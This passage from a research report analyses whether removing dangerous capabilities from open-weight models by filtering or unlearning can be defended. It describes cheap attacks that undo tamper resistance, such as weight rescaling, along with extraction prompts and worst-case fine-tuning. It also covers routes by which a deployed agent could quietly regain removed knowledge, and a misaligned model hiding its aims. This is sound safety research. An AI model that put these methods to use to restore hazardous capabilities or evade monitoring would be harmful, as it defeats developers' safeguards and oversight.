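The same researchers re-examined the models from *Deep Ignorance*, whose resistance to fine-tuning is the best-known evidence for data filtering. They rescaled some of the filtered model's weights so that the changes cancelled out, which left its answers the same but made it learn faster in training. The rescaling takes one pass over the affected weights and needs no data. They then trained the models on 1,173 biology questions from WMDP and tested them on 100 others.

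| Model | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on held-out questions | Median updates to reach 60% on training questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |

On the training questions, the rescaled filtered model matched the unfiltered one. On the held-out questions, rescaling narrowed the gap between them from 14.7 points to 6. The held-out score matters more to a safety case, because a model can improve on training questions by memorising the answers. But the test had only 100 held-out questions, so the remaining gap is six questions, and the filtered model's score varied by about five points between runs.

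In the last row of the table, rescaling in the opposite direction made the unfiltered model, from which nothing had been removed, learn more slowly than the filtered one. A developer could make a model appear tamper-resistant this way, deliberately or by accident, and an attacker could reverse the rescaling with almost no effort.

Rosati and colleagues go further and call the original tamper-resistance results "simply artifacts" of how the weights represent the model, but their experiment doesn't establish this. It sped up the filtered model but not the unfiltered one. A fair comparison would give each model the rescaling and settings that suit an attacker best. The attack was also small, with 293 updates, three random seeds, one learning rate and plain gradient descent. The researchers did not repeat the original, much longer attack with rescaled weights, and other optimisers may respond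 differently to rescaling. The retest does show that a change that takes almost no effort can remove more than half of a measured advantage, so the original measurements can't be trusted as a minimum.

A separate experiment on a very small language model, BERT-Tiny, compared an unlearned model with one that had never learned the material, which most unlearning studies don't do. The researchers taught the model to classify news articles and then made it unlearn two of the four categories. The unlearned model needed 252 updates on average to recover, while a copy that had never had the news training needed only 75, so unlearning seemed to have added resistance. Rescaling removed this advantage in the one run where the researchers tried it, cutting recovery time from 280 updates to 25. The comparison is imperfect because the untrained copy was also much worse at the two categories the unlearned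 model had kept. Even so, when an unlearned model appears harder to teach than one that never learned the subject, the extra resistance may come from how its weights are arranged, and an attacker may be able to undo that easily.

### Is the knowledge gone or only hidden?

In 2024, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger published a test that distinguishes restoring old knowledge from teaching new knowledge. They split the facts that unlearning should have removed into two groups, so that knowing one group does not help in guessing the other. They then fine-tune the model on the first group and test it on the second. If accuracy on the second group rises, the fine-tuning cannot have taught those facts, so they must still have been in the weights. For facts that models had learned in their original training, fine-tuning restored at least 88% of the accuracy they had before unlearning. This held for every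 unlearning method tested that left the model's other abilities largely intact.

A positive result means that restoring the capability probably costs far less than teaching the subject. An attacker also needs only some of the material, because training on part of it brings back the rest. A negative result is harder to interpret, because the knowledge may be gone or the fine-tuning may have been too weak to bring it out. Even if the knowledge is gone, the test doesn't measure the cost of teaching the subject again, which Rosati and colleagues' example shows could be very low.

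Even after perfect removal, a little related training might quickly restore the facts, so their return in the test doesn't prove that they were still in the weights. This objection hardly matters for a safety case, since an attacker could restore the facts in the same way.

One of Deeb and Roger's four datasets consisted of invented birthdays that they had added to a model by fine-tuning. The first version of this dataset mistakenly listed some names with more than one date. After they corrected it, the test could no longer recover the birthdays, although it still recovered the real facts in the other three datasets. Researchers who test unlearning on facts added by fine-tuning may therefore overestimate how well it works on knowledge from a model's original training.

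Standard tests can miss knowledge that someone could recover without any training. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026) reports one case, which Microsoft Research publicised in November 2026 in *Forgotten, or just hidden?*. The researchers taught a 3-billion-parameter model facts about 200 fictitious authors, then used four unlearning methods to remove the facts about two of them. Three of the methods scored above 0.91 out of 1 on Forget Quality, a standard measure of how closely a model resembles one that never saw the removed facts.

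A second language model then wrote prompts to extract the facts, using eight approaches such as role-play and false claims of authority, and revised the prompts that failed. Between 72.8% and 84.3% of the responses leaked information, compared with 87.5% for the unmodified model. When the researchers instead translated the questions into seven other languages, only 2.95% of the responses counted as leaks, though under a different scoring rule. Testers who had tried only translation might have concluded that the facts were gone.

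The leak rates probably overstate how much the models retained. An automated judge decided what counted as a leak, and a human checker agreed with it in only seven of ten cases. In two of the other three, the judge had accepted a plausible but wrong answer. The paper's main example is also weak evidence. The model correctly gave Kuwait City as the birthplace of an author called Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, which it could have guessed from the name. Running the same prompts on a model never trained on the two authors would show how many answers can be guessed, but Gupta and colleagues compare the leak rates only with the model trained on everything. The study covers 40 questions about invented people, so it shows that a high forgetting score can be misleading but not how often this happens with dangerous knowledge.

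Research on real cybersecurity knowledge supports the same conclusion. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that most of the unlearning methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), gives the counts. Some of the unlearned models scored close to chance when they had to choose a letter from A to D. But when the researchers compared the probabilities that each model gave to the full text of the answers, 14 of the 23 unlearned models still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they could answer before unlearning.

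In several models, resetting a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons (individual computing units) to their state before unlearning brought some of the right answers back to first place. This is better evidence about what knowledge remains in a model than about the resources an attacker would need to recover it. Resetting the neurons requires the original model, and an attacker who had that would have no use for the unlearned one.

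### Testing for the worst case

A developer can also ask how much capability a large budget would produce, instead of how large a budget a given capability requires. If K(a, B) is the highest level that actor *a* can reach with budget B, then C(a, k) is greater than B exactly when K(a, B) is less than k. An experiment therefore comes closest to supporting a minimum cost when it uses a large budget and still fails to reach level k.

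OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, from August 2025, is the main example. Before releasing the weights of its gpt-oss models, the company tried to make them as dangerous as it could in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, its researchers collected tasks related to creating biological threats and trained the model on them by reinforcement learning (rewarding successful attempts), with access to a web browser. For cybersecurity, they trained it to solve capture-the-flag exercises as a coding agent. The resulting models performed worse than o3, an OpenAI model that the company had already rated below its "High" level of risk in both fields, though they may have slightly exceeded other open models in biology. OpenAI said these results contributed to its decision to release the weights.

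This kind of test has two advantages over an ordinary fine-tuning attack. The testers know the model well and have more expertise than most attackers. They also let the model use a browser, so the biology result reflects what it can look up as well as what it learned in training. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) recommends that developers treat worst-case fine-tuning as a necessary step before releasing weights. Casper and colleagues knew of no frontier open model other than gpt-oss whose developer had reported such a test before release.

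Tse and colleagues write that simulated tampering gives tighter upper bounds on what someone could extract from a model. The result is an upper bound only if the testers do at least as well as the best attacker. Otherwise, attackers can reach the measured level and may exceed it. OpenAI's test of its own product, gpt-oss, reflects the training methods of mid-2025. It also provides little evidence about removal. Casper and colleagues report that OpenAI's researchers found data filtering ineffective on gpt-oss, so the case for release depended on how weak the model remained after hostile training rather than on the cost of restoring a removed capability.

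### What a credible minimum requires

Since no test can cover every route, a developer can defend a minimum cost only for particular attacks and a particular amount of searching. The developer should first specify the attack family, including the optimisers, the weights the attacker may train, the range of learning rates, the data and any changes made before training. Every family should include changes that need almost no resources, such as rescaling. Casper and colleagues list other modifications that researchers have rarely tried against tamper-resistant models, including pruning (deleting some of the weights), merging the model with another, and storing the weights at lower precision. A developer who leaves these out should state this in the safety case, which also needs a separate argument for routes, such as retrieval, that do not alter the model.

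The developer also has to state how extensively the testers searched, because a small search that fails is weak evidence. If testers try 40 randomly chosen combinations of settings and all of them fail, they can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 7% of the combinations in that family would succeed, since 0.93^40 is about 0.05. If the true share were 7%, an attacker trying combinations at random would need about 14 attempts on average, which would cost about $1,100 at $79 an attempt. The search may also have been too narrow if the best setting found is at the edge of the range tried. In the BERT-Tiny experiment, recovery was fastest at the highest of three learning rates, both with and without rescaling, so a higher rate might have worked even better.

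Independent testers are necessary because developers have little reason to keep looking for attacks once their defence appears to hold. Casper and colleagues warn that without common tests, developers may be tempted to game evaluations with superficial safeguards. Testers need access to the model's weights because they cannot try rescaling or most kinds of fine-tuning through a chat interface. They should also be free to choose their own attacks.

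Comparison with a model that never learned the subject helps show whether the measured cost is plausible. For unlearning, the ideal comparison is a model trained in the same way but without the dangerous material. If the unlearned model regains the capability much faster than this model learns it, knowledge has survived. If it does so much more slowly, the testers should suspect that they chose poor settings. Training such a comparison model at frontier scale would cost as much as the original training run, so developers will probably have to test smaller pairs of models and argue that the results also hold at that scale. A filtered model is already close to this ideal, so for filtering it is more useful to attack the unfiltered model with equal effort, which the *Deep Ignorance* retest did not do.

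The last requirement is a safety margin between the cheapest attack found and the minimum claimed. Tse and colleagues argue that risk estimates for open models are more uncertain than those for models behind a controlled interface, and that developers should report this uncertainty, but they give no figure. Rescaling BERT-Tiny cut recovery time by a factor of 11, and the gap between reported and independently tested resistance may be about as large, depending on how many examples each step used. Anything less than a tenfold margin would therefore be hard to defend, and even that allows only for the kinds of improvement that researchers have already found. For the largest protein model, a tenfold margin would reduce the defensible minimum to between $5 and $8.

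## Can the cost exceed any plausible attacker's budget?

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, a safety case based on removing a capability depends entirely on the claim that attackers can't afford to restore it. That claim can probably hold for people with little money and no machine-learning skill. It is very unlikely to hold for every plausible attacker, because other people's models limit how high the cost can go and one attacker who pays it can share the result with everyone else.

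*Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (2026) writes the claim as an inequality. A capability counts as removed if

M_f(cast(a(θ))) ≤ τ for every attack *a* in A(B) and every test format *f*,

where θ stands for the edited weights, A(B) for the attacks that a budget B allows, "cast" for the numerical precision at which the model runs, M for its score on the dangerous subject and τ for the highest acceptable score. The edit must also leave the model's other abilities almost intact. Under this definition, "removed" means nothing until someone states B.

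### What a budget consists of

An attacker's budget includes more than money. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes attackers by six attributes, each divided into levels. The money levels are under $1,000, up to $50,000, up to $1 million, up to $10 million, and above $10 million. The time levels run from less than a day to more than six months. The other attributes are technical skill, knowledge of the dangerous subject, organisation, and infrastructure such as laboratories. The table below simplifies these into three attackers and the five components that matter for restoring a capability.

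| Component | Lone individual | Funded group | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Up to about $50,000, rented | $50,000 to $10 million, rented | Over $10 million, often its own |
| Data | Public sources | Public sources, plus material made with expert help | Private collections and laboratories |
| Skill | Often unable to alter weights | A few specialists | Whole teams |
| Time | Days to months | Months | Years |
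| Access | Published weights | Published weights, perhaps an insider | Can try to steal weights |
| What binds | Skill, then data | Data and subject experts | Usually nothing |

For a lone individual, skill is the main obstacle at the prices measured so far, since almost anyone can afford $100 of computing time. Zhang places people who can change weights directly at the fourth of five skill levels. But such people are not rare. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open text models to disable their safeguards. Teaching a model a missing subject is harder than disabling its safeguards, because the attacker must also know which material to use.

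A funded group can hire someone to run the training. It will have more trouble finding an expert who can choose the right biology papers and is willing to help. A state can usually obtain all five components, or train its own model, so a budget claim should explicitly exclude states.

Developers rarely say which attackers they have in mind. Zhang collected the descriptions of attackers in twelve companies' safety policies, and only one includes a sum of money. It comes from Magic, which makes coding models, and describes a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million in compute. The policies of Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia describe no attacker at all, and major developers of open models, such as DeepSeek and MiniMax, have published very little on the subject. Outside the companies, *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues,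 2025) defines a novice as someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000.

Stolen weights involve a different class of attacker, because a thief has already overcome the developer's security. The research organisation RAND sorts such thieves into five levels, summarised by Zhang. The second-lowest is one skilled person with a few weeks and up to $10,000, and the highest is a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states. Anyone who can steal weights from a well-defended laboratory can probably also afford to restore a capability at the prices measured so far. Removal therefore adds little protection against the thief, though it may slow others down if the thief publishes the weights.

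### Why the cost has a ceiling

The cost of restoring a capability can never exceed the price of the outside option, the cheapest substitute for the model. Call that price O(a, k) for an actor *a* and a capability level *k*. Someone who holds a model's files can delete the weights and put another system in their place, either one that already exists or one they have trained themselves. Replacement is therefore one of the routes open to the attacker. Since C(a, k) is the minimum over all routes,

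C(a, k) ≤ O(a, k).

The protection is worth only O, even if replacing a model doesn't count as restoring it and C can therefore exceed O.

A developer has some control over C and almost none over O. If a competitor publishes an equally capable model without filtering its training data, O falls to the cost of downloading that model, however thoroughly the first developer removed the capability.

The outside option also costs less than a full training run if the attacker can start from someone else's general-purpose model. *Token Buncher* (2025), a study of attacks that make models comply with harmful requests, compares two ways of getting a harmful model. Instruction-tuning a public base model (training it to follow instructions) takes 500 to 2,560 chip-hours, roughly 270 to 1,400 times as much as fine-tuning a finished model. At $4 per chip-hour, instruction-tuning still costs only about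 $2,000 to $10,000. These figures are for making a model comply, and adding missing knowledge could cost more.

OpenAI considered attackers' outside option when it decided to release gpt-oss. On most of its biology tests, another open model already scored at or near the level of the released version, so OpenAI concluded that the release added little risk. It maximised the dangerous abilities of gpt-oss but did not do the same for the competing models, and acknowledged that it had therefore underestimated their abilities.

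### The contrast with cryptography

The work needed to break a cipher has no comparable ceiling. Each extra bit in a key doubles the number of keys an attacker must try, while the legitimate user's work hardly changes. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values, and a machine testing 10^18 of them per second would need about ten trillion years to try them all. A designer who wants more protection can use a 256-bit key. All this assumes that nobody finds a much better attack than trying keys.

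An encryption key is a random number that the attacker cannot look up or work out from other sources, whereas a removed capability consists of knowledge about the world, which other people have and any sufficiently general model can learn. Encrypting a message takes a fraction of a second and breaking the cipher could take longer than the age of the universe, but restoring a capability never takes more compute than training the model again without the filter. A developer could try to make the model slow to learn anything new, but this would also hinder legitimate fine-tuning, which is one of the main reasons to publish weights.

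### A model trained with 10^26 operations

Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^26 operations, filters out a dangerous subject and publishes the weights. With the assumptions used earlier (an H100 chip at 34% utilisation and $4 an hour), a dollar buys about 3 × 10^17 operations. The full training run would cost about $330 million.

The cost of recovery depends on what share of that compute an attacker needs. The attack in *Deep Ignorance* used 0.055% as many tokens as the model's original training. At the same share, an attack on the larger model would take 5.5 × 10^22 operations and cost about $180,000. Applying this share to the larger model is an assumption, since the attack may not have fully restored the capability and the share may change as models grow.

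The table shows how much the answer depends on that assumption. The first row applies if the attacker needs 305 million tokens, the same number as in *Deep Ignorance*, whatever the size of the model. If the ratio of training tokens to parameters is also the same, about 80 to 1, the model has roughly 456 billion parameters.

| Assumption | Share of training compute | Cost | Who could not pay |
|---|---|---|---|
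| Same number of tokens as in *Deep Ignorance* | 0.0008% | $2,800 | People with less than $1,000 |
| Same share as in *Deep Ignorance*, less a tenfold safety margin | 0.0055% | $18,000 | Also RAND's second-level attacker, with $10,000 |
| Same share as in *Deep Ignorance* | 0.055% | $180,000 | Also a novice with $30,000 |
| Highest share in the protein study | 0.42% | $1.4 million | Also Magic's undergraduate, with $1 million |
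| Full cost of training | 100% | $330 million | Almost everyone except states and the largest companies |

The first four rows differ by a factor of 500, and we can't tell from the existing experiments which is closest to the truth. A cost of $180,000 would exceed the budgets of most lone individuals but few funded groups. The tenfold margin for attacks that testers have missed would reduce it to $18,000, which the novice with $30,000 could afford.

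Time would be a minor obstacle for anyone who could pay. The $180,000 buys about 45,000 chip-hours, which would take almost eight months on a single eight-chip machine but only about a week on 256 rented chips.

The $330 million in the last row would be the real cost only if nothing the model had learned helped the attacker and no cheaper substitute existed.

### From effort to expected harm

A dollar cost does not measure how much harm it prevents. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues offer a way to connect the two for a different kind of protection. Their hypothetical developer serves an AI assistant that could help a novice cause large-scale harm, and relies on refusals, automated filters and account bans to prevent this.

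Experts first write a set of harmful requests that represent what a novice would need to ask. A red team, paid according to its success, then tries to get answers despite the safeguards. The developer records how long each member takes to get one answer, two answers, and so on. A separate test measures how much time real users would lose to bans, and the developer adds this to the recorded times. The developer then combines and extrapolates the results to get E(r), the time needed to evade the safeguards for *r* requests.

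The next step is an uplift model, which turns this effort into expected harm. If a novice can make Q useful requests a day, *r* requests take r/Q days without safeguards and r/Q + E(r) days with them. The model assumes that the same answers give the same chance of success, only later:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q),

where p_pre and p_post are the chances of success without and with safeguards. Suppose, for example, that a novice needs 100 answers and can use ten a day. If evading the safeguards takes 60 days in total, the novice reaches on day 70 the chance of success that an unprotected assistant would have given on day 10. Many people would have given up by then.

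Expected annual harm is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt,

where *a* is here the number of attempts a year, D the expected damage from a successful one, p(t) the chance of success after time *t*, and f(t) the distribution of the time that attackers are willing to spend. The developer calculates R for a world with the protected assistant and for a world with no assistant. The difference is the uplift, and the developer releases the assistant only if the estimated risk is below a set threshold. Testing continues after release, and the developer undertakes to correct a dangerous deployment within a month.

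Many of the inputs come from expert judgement, and Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters". The method's advantage is that reviewers can see which estimate they disagree with and how much the result depends on it.

Reacquisition cost can take the place of evasion effort with a small change. An attacker pays it once, before the first request, and can then ask anything without resistance. If G(C) is the share of attempts made by people who are able and willing to pay C, then

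uplift = a × D × G(C) × (P_pre − P_none),

where P_pre and P_none are the average chances of success with the full capability and with no model at all. If there were 50 attempts a year and 2% of the attackers could pay $180,000, one attempt a year would benefit. A budget claim says that G(C) is close to zero. To support it, a developer would need to know how much attackers can spend as well as what recovery costs.

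### One payment, many users

This substitution fails when people share the models they restore. The uplift model assumes attempts are independent, so that one attacker's success does not help the next. That simplification is reasonable for safeguards that each user must evade, but a restored model is a file, and anyone who receives a copy gets the capability without paying for the training. Tse and colleagues note that a single modification can give many users a compromised model.

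With sharing, G(C) gives way to S, the probability that somebody has restored the capability and released the result:

uplift = a × D × S × (P_pre − P_none).

If *n* parties can afford the cost and each has an independent probability *q* of restoring and sharing the model, the probability that at least one does so is S = 1 − (1 − q)^n. With 100 such parties and a 1% chance for each, S is 63%. A higher cost still helps because fewer parties can pay it, but the relevant budget is now that of the richest party who would share the model. If 1,000 people use a copy that cost $180,000 to restore, the cost averages $180 per user, and 999 of them may have paid nothing.

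The person who restores the model need not want to harm anyone. A hobbyist might object to the restriction, or a research group might want a better virology model and publish it for colleagues. People have also shared models altered for harmful purposes. Casper and colleagues report that modified open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

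Users can also share ways around an assistant's safeguards. Clymer and colleagues simulate what happens when a method that works on every request becomes public. In their example, the risk takes three months to cross the threshold, so a developer who responds within one month can keep the risk below it. A developer who has published the weights has no comparable response.

Each user still needs resources to run a shared model. Tse and colleagues note that the largest open models take substantial compute and expertise to run as well as to fine-tune, which limits the risk mainly to well-resourced actors. A state that restored a model for a weapons programme would also have reason to keep it secret. Both considerations lower the expected harm, but nobody appears to have estimated S for a removed capability. Leaving sharing out of a safety case amounts to assuming that S is zero.

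### Is data the real barrier?

Compute was cheap in all the recovery experiments, so some researchers propose restricting data instead. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke et al., 2026) argues that computing and coding resources are now widely accessible, while biological data is relatively costly to produce and requires expertise. It proposes five levels of control. Most biological data would stay unrestricted at level 0. Level 1 covers the sequences and structures of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include animals and plants. Levels 2 and 3 cover data on traits such as host range and transmissibility, and level 4 covers variants that experiments have shown to be more dangerous than natural strains. At the upper levels, researchers would send their code to a secure facility that holds the data, and only checked results would leave. *Biological data governance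 in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black et al., 2026) also calls for restrictions on a narrow set of pathogen data.

Unlike removing a capability from one model, restricting data raises the cost of training a substitute as well as the cost of restoring the capability, because both require the same data. The protein experiments give this idea some support. When Maiwald and colleagues left only some viral families out of a 650-million-parameter model's training data, performance fell mainly on those families. The model apparently could not learn much about them from their relatives, which the researchers call encouraging for data controls.

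But the proposal would apply only to newly created data. When a developer filters a public web crawl, an attacker could download the same crawl and use a similar filter to collect the removed documents. O'Brien and colleagues report that the filtering run in *Deep Ignorance* took about a day and a half on 80 H100 chips, which would cost about $11,500 at $4 per chip-hour. The collection would include many harmless documents, and training on it would probably teach a model the subject less efficiently than training on selected scientific papers.

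Other researchers doubt that the dangerous capabilities depend on restricted data. *Responsible AI in biotechnology* reports that some experts think biological design often relies on unrelated or widely available data. Trump, Groff-Vindman and Cummings (2026), in *The time window before biological AI spreads*, suggest that large collections of genomes from unregulated organisms may also add to advanced capabilities. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues acknowledge that several models predict viral fitness from sequences alone, and say their levels would need revision if models can generalise well enough from such data. The protein model that recovered part of its viral performance without any viral data also suggests that dangerous capabilities may not depend entirely on restricted data.

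Data may also become cheaper to make. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* describes laboratory measurements of biological function as a current barrier to more capable models, but notes that automated laboratories can do a growing share of the work. Language models can also produce some kinds of training data. OpenAI had its o3 model insert errors into laboratory protocols from the internet to teach gpt-oss to correct them. But OpenAI also said that building some of its datasets took more expertise than a novice is likely to have.

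Scarce data therefore protects most where the capability depends on new experimental results that few laboratories hold. It protects much less where the knowledge is already in published papers. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that a good collection would cost tens of thousands of dollars. That cost could stop a lone individual but not a funded group.

### The evidence a budget claim needs

Published work covers parts of a budget claim, for different models and in different settings.

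| Evidence needed | Closest published example | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker class with stated limits on every resource | Clymer and colleagues' novice, with less than $30,000 | A limit on machine-learning skill |
| A minimum cost across all routes, for a model of the size released | Maiwald and colleagues' full recovery of a 3-billion-parameter protein model | Routes other than fine-tuning, and any result at frontier scale |
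| The price of data and expertise | O'Brien and colleagues' estimate of tens of thousands of dollars | A measurement of how recovery changes with cheaper data |
| The price of the outside option | OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with other open models | Equal effort to strengthen the other models |
| The probability that someone restores and shares the model | Casper and colleagues' account of modified models already in circulation | An estimate for removed knowledge |

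No published safety case appears to supply all five. OpenAI's assessment of gpt-oss comes closest, because OpenAI specified a capable attacker and then acted as that attacker. The attacker has machine-learning expertise, can collect dangerous training data and has a compute budget of at least $1 million, but cannot build a comparable model from scratch. The assessment does not establish a reacquisition cost, though, because OpenAI had cut several biology datasets in the model's training by only about half, which removed hardly any capability.

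## Could a deployed agent pay the cost without being noticed?

The slack claim is that restoring a removed capability would take more resources than a deployed agent can use without anyone noticing. The claim fails for knowledge in documents that the agent is allowed to open, because reading them takes almost no resources. It is more plausible for knowledge that the agent can neither look up nor work out. Even then, a large organisation could easily overlook the computing time needed to fine-tune a small model.

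### The routes open to an agent

An agent has at least five ways to restore a capability. They use different resources, and their results last for different lengths of time.

| Route | Example | Main resource | How long the result lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Opening a scientific paper or an internal document | Access to the source | Until the text leaves the model's context |
| Keeping notes | Saving a summary for later tasks | Storage that outlives the task | Until someone deletes the notes |
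| Reasoning | Deriving a method from general principles | Working time | Until the task ends, unless the agent saves it |
| Experience | Trying something and recording what worked | Working time and tools that give feedback | As long as the records |
| Training | Fine-tuning a model on the missing subject | Chips, data and permission to start jobs | As long as the model's files |

Instead of training itself, the agent could train a separate, smaller model and consult it as a tool. It could do this even where only the developer holds the agent's weights, as in many organisations. If its network access allows, it could also download an unfiltered model that someone else has published.

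The slack claim has to hold for whichever of these routes takes the fewest resources. *UnUnlearning* (2024) argues that forgotten knowledge can return through a model's *context*, the text available to it while it works. Even a model that has unlearned something perfectly can then behave as if it knew the material. The paper concludes that developers also need to filter content while the model is in use.

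### Reading costs almost nothing

O'Brien and colleagues tested this on their filtered biology models. They gave another language model the abstracts of 1,000 papers related to biological threats and had it write one multiple-choice question about each. The questions were meant to be hard for non-experts, answerable from memory by experts, and trivial for anyone with the abstract. When the researchers supplied the abstracts, the filtered models did well. Models with both filtering and circuit breaking could not use the abstracts, but that protection failed when the researchers fine-tuned the models and also supplied the abstracts.

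This route takes very little computation. A model performs about two operations per parameter for each token it processes, so a 400-token abstract takes a 6.9-billion-parameter model about 5.5 × 10^12 operations. An H100 chip at 34% utilisation does that in less than a fiftieth of a second. The agent could read more than two million abstracts before it used as much computing time as the fine-tuning attack on the same model.

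O'Brien and colleagues point out that if a search tool can find the dangerous information, a person could use the tool without the model, so the model probably adds little. This reduces the concern about misuse by humans, but not about misuse by the agent itself.

In that experiment the researchers gave the model the right passage. In *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether unlearned models could find the information themselves. They used negative preference optimisation, an unlearning method that trains a model away from the answers it should forget, and then gave the models tools such as web search and document retrieval. One test covered facts about famous people and the other covered the *Harry Potter* books. Higher scores mean that more of the forgotten material appeared in the answers.

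| Test and model | Original | Unlearned | Original with tools | Unlearned with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous people, Qwen-3-4B | 57.7 | 44.6 | 74.6 | 68.6 |
| *Harry Potter*, Qwen-3-4B | 37.9 | 9.7 | 43.3 | 29.8 |
| *Harry Potter*, Qwen-2.5-7B | 17.7 | 10.0 | 34.9 | 32.9 |

On the questions about famous people, the unlearned model with tools scored higher than the original model did without them. The fairer comparison is between the two models with tools, where the unlearned model was only 6 points behind, compared with 13.1 points when neither had tools. In the other two rows, tools also closed at least half of the gap. Unlearned agents generally called their tools more often than the original agent did, so unlearning seems to have made them rely more on reading.

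Chen and colleagues propose a second stage of training that penalises an agent for looking for or revealing the forgotten material. This lowered the score on famous people from 68.6 to 47.5, which is still slightly above the unlearned model's score without tools. An agent trained this way can still read and use a relevant passage, but it has learned not to look for one. A safety case that relies on such training is therefore an argument about the agent's behaviour rather than its inability.

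### Mixed results from AUBench

In *Can Agents Truly Forget?*, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026) got less consistent results with AUBench, a benchmark for unlearning in agents. They tested two models with about 8 billion parameters and three unlearning methods, using 200 questions about invented authors whom the models should have forgotten. The score measures how many words an answer shares with the correct one.

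Access to a store of saved memories raised this score in five of the six combinations. The largest rise was for Qwen3-8B with one of the methods, from 16.8% to 30.1%. With both the memory store and web search, the score reached 36.9%, though the agent called the search tool on only 0.5% of the questions. Web search alone lowered the scores for both forgotten and retained facts in all six combinations, partly because Qwen3-8B often returned an empty answer. An empty answer is a failure to use the tool and is not evidence of whether the model had forgotten.

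Lin and colleagues conclude that memory can restore forgotten answers, but their paper leaves some doubt. According to a caption, the memory store contains no record of the forgotten authors, while the dataset description suggests that it covers all 200 authors. If the records were missing, scores may have risen only because the answers were closer in form to the reference answers. The researchers also prepared the memories in advance and kept them fixed, so AUBench does not measure what an agent could restore by writing and improving its own notes.

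### Reading about a skill

All three studies test facts, and most of the answers are short enough to copy from a source. A dangerous capability usually also involves skills that are harder to learn by reading, such as planning an experiment or working out why one failed.

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) tested an extreme case in *Introducing talkie*. They trained language models, the largest with 13 billion parameters, on text from before 1931, which should contain no computer code. They then showed the models a few Python functions and gave them 100 attempts at each problem in a standard programming test. Every correct solution was a one-line program or a small change to one of the examples. In one case, the model changed a plus sign to a minus sign to turn a function that encodes a message into one that decodes it. Performance improved only slowly with model size.

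These models lacked everything that people have learned about computers since 1930. A filtered model would usually lack one narrow subject and keep related skills, so reading should help it much more. Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) studied a closer case in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* They took three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters and made each unlearn 20 famous algorithms, one at a time, including Dijkstra's method for finding the shortest path through a network. They then set programming problems that required the missing algorithm and let the model run code and revise its answer.

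The two models trained to reason at length solved problems for all 20 algorithms at least once when given a step-by-step description of the algorithm in plain language. Their average success rates were about 73%, compared with 30% and 35% without a description. Results varied widely by algorithm. One model went from never succeeding to always succeeding on an algorithm that reverses a step in data compression, but even with the description it succeeded in less than 5% of attempts on an algorithm that finds a route using every link in a network exactly once. A written method is therefore often, but not always, enough to restore a skill when the model still has the surrounding skills.

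### Reasoning without a source

The same experiment also tested the three models without hints. For 9 of the 20 algorithms, no model succeeded in any of its 128 attempts. The models recovered 11 of the 12 algorithms that a programming site rates as fairly easy and none of the six that it rates as harder.

Incomplete unlearning may explain some of the successes, because a model that retains part of an algorithm doesn't have to invent it from scratch. This makes recovering the algorithm by reasoning look easier than it is. The size of the models has the opposite effect, which probably matters more for a safety case, because an organisation in late 2026 would deploy a far more capable agent that could reason its way to the algorithm more easily.

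Even if a model fails 128 times out of 128, its true success rate could be as high as 2.3%, at 95% confidence. At that rate it would need about 43 attempts on average to succeed once, and a deployed agent might have time for thousands.

Feedback helped the models succeed more often but did not widen the range of algorithms they could recover. One of the reasoning models succeeded 20.5% of the time when it received no comments on its failed attempts, 30.1% when it reviewed its own failures, and 36.6% when a stronger model reviewed them. In all three conditions it recovered 10 of the 20 algorithms. Of these results, this comes closest to measuring learning from experience, but each attempt started afresh. An agent that keeps a record of earlier failures might do better.

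### What missing knowledge can still prevent

Some researchers think that removing knowledge would limit even a system that was working against its developers. Roger (2024), in *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, favours removing two kinds of information. The first is very hard to rediscover from scratch, such as virology or facts about the system's own situation, including who runs the laboratory that built it. The second is information that an AI system could probably work out with enough thinking time, such as known types of software vulnerability, persuasion strategies and reasons for a misaligned system to pretend to be aligned. Roger favours removing this too because the system would have to work it out in a written chain of thought (the reasoning that a model produces before it answers), which people could monitor.

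Bruce Lee, who led the distillation experiments on unlearning, makes a similar argument in *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. If a model secretly wants to infiltrate safety research but doesn't know where researchers hold their discussions or what their tests look like, the damage it can do is "bounded by its ignorance". The model might figure these things out, but Lee expects this to be easier to catch as long as models reason in natural language.

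Roger's division is about what a system can derive, but a safety case for an agent with tools also has to cover what the agent can look up.

| | The agent can derive it | The agent cannot derive it |
|---|---|---|
| **The agent can look it up** | Known types of software vulnerability, with web access | Published virology, with web access |
| **The agent cannot look it up** | The same vulnerabilities, without web access | Unpublished laboratory results, or test details that the organisation keeps from the agent |

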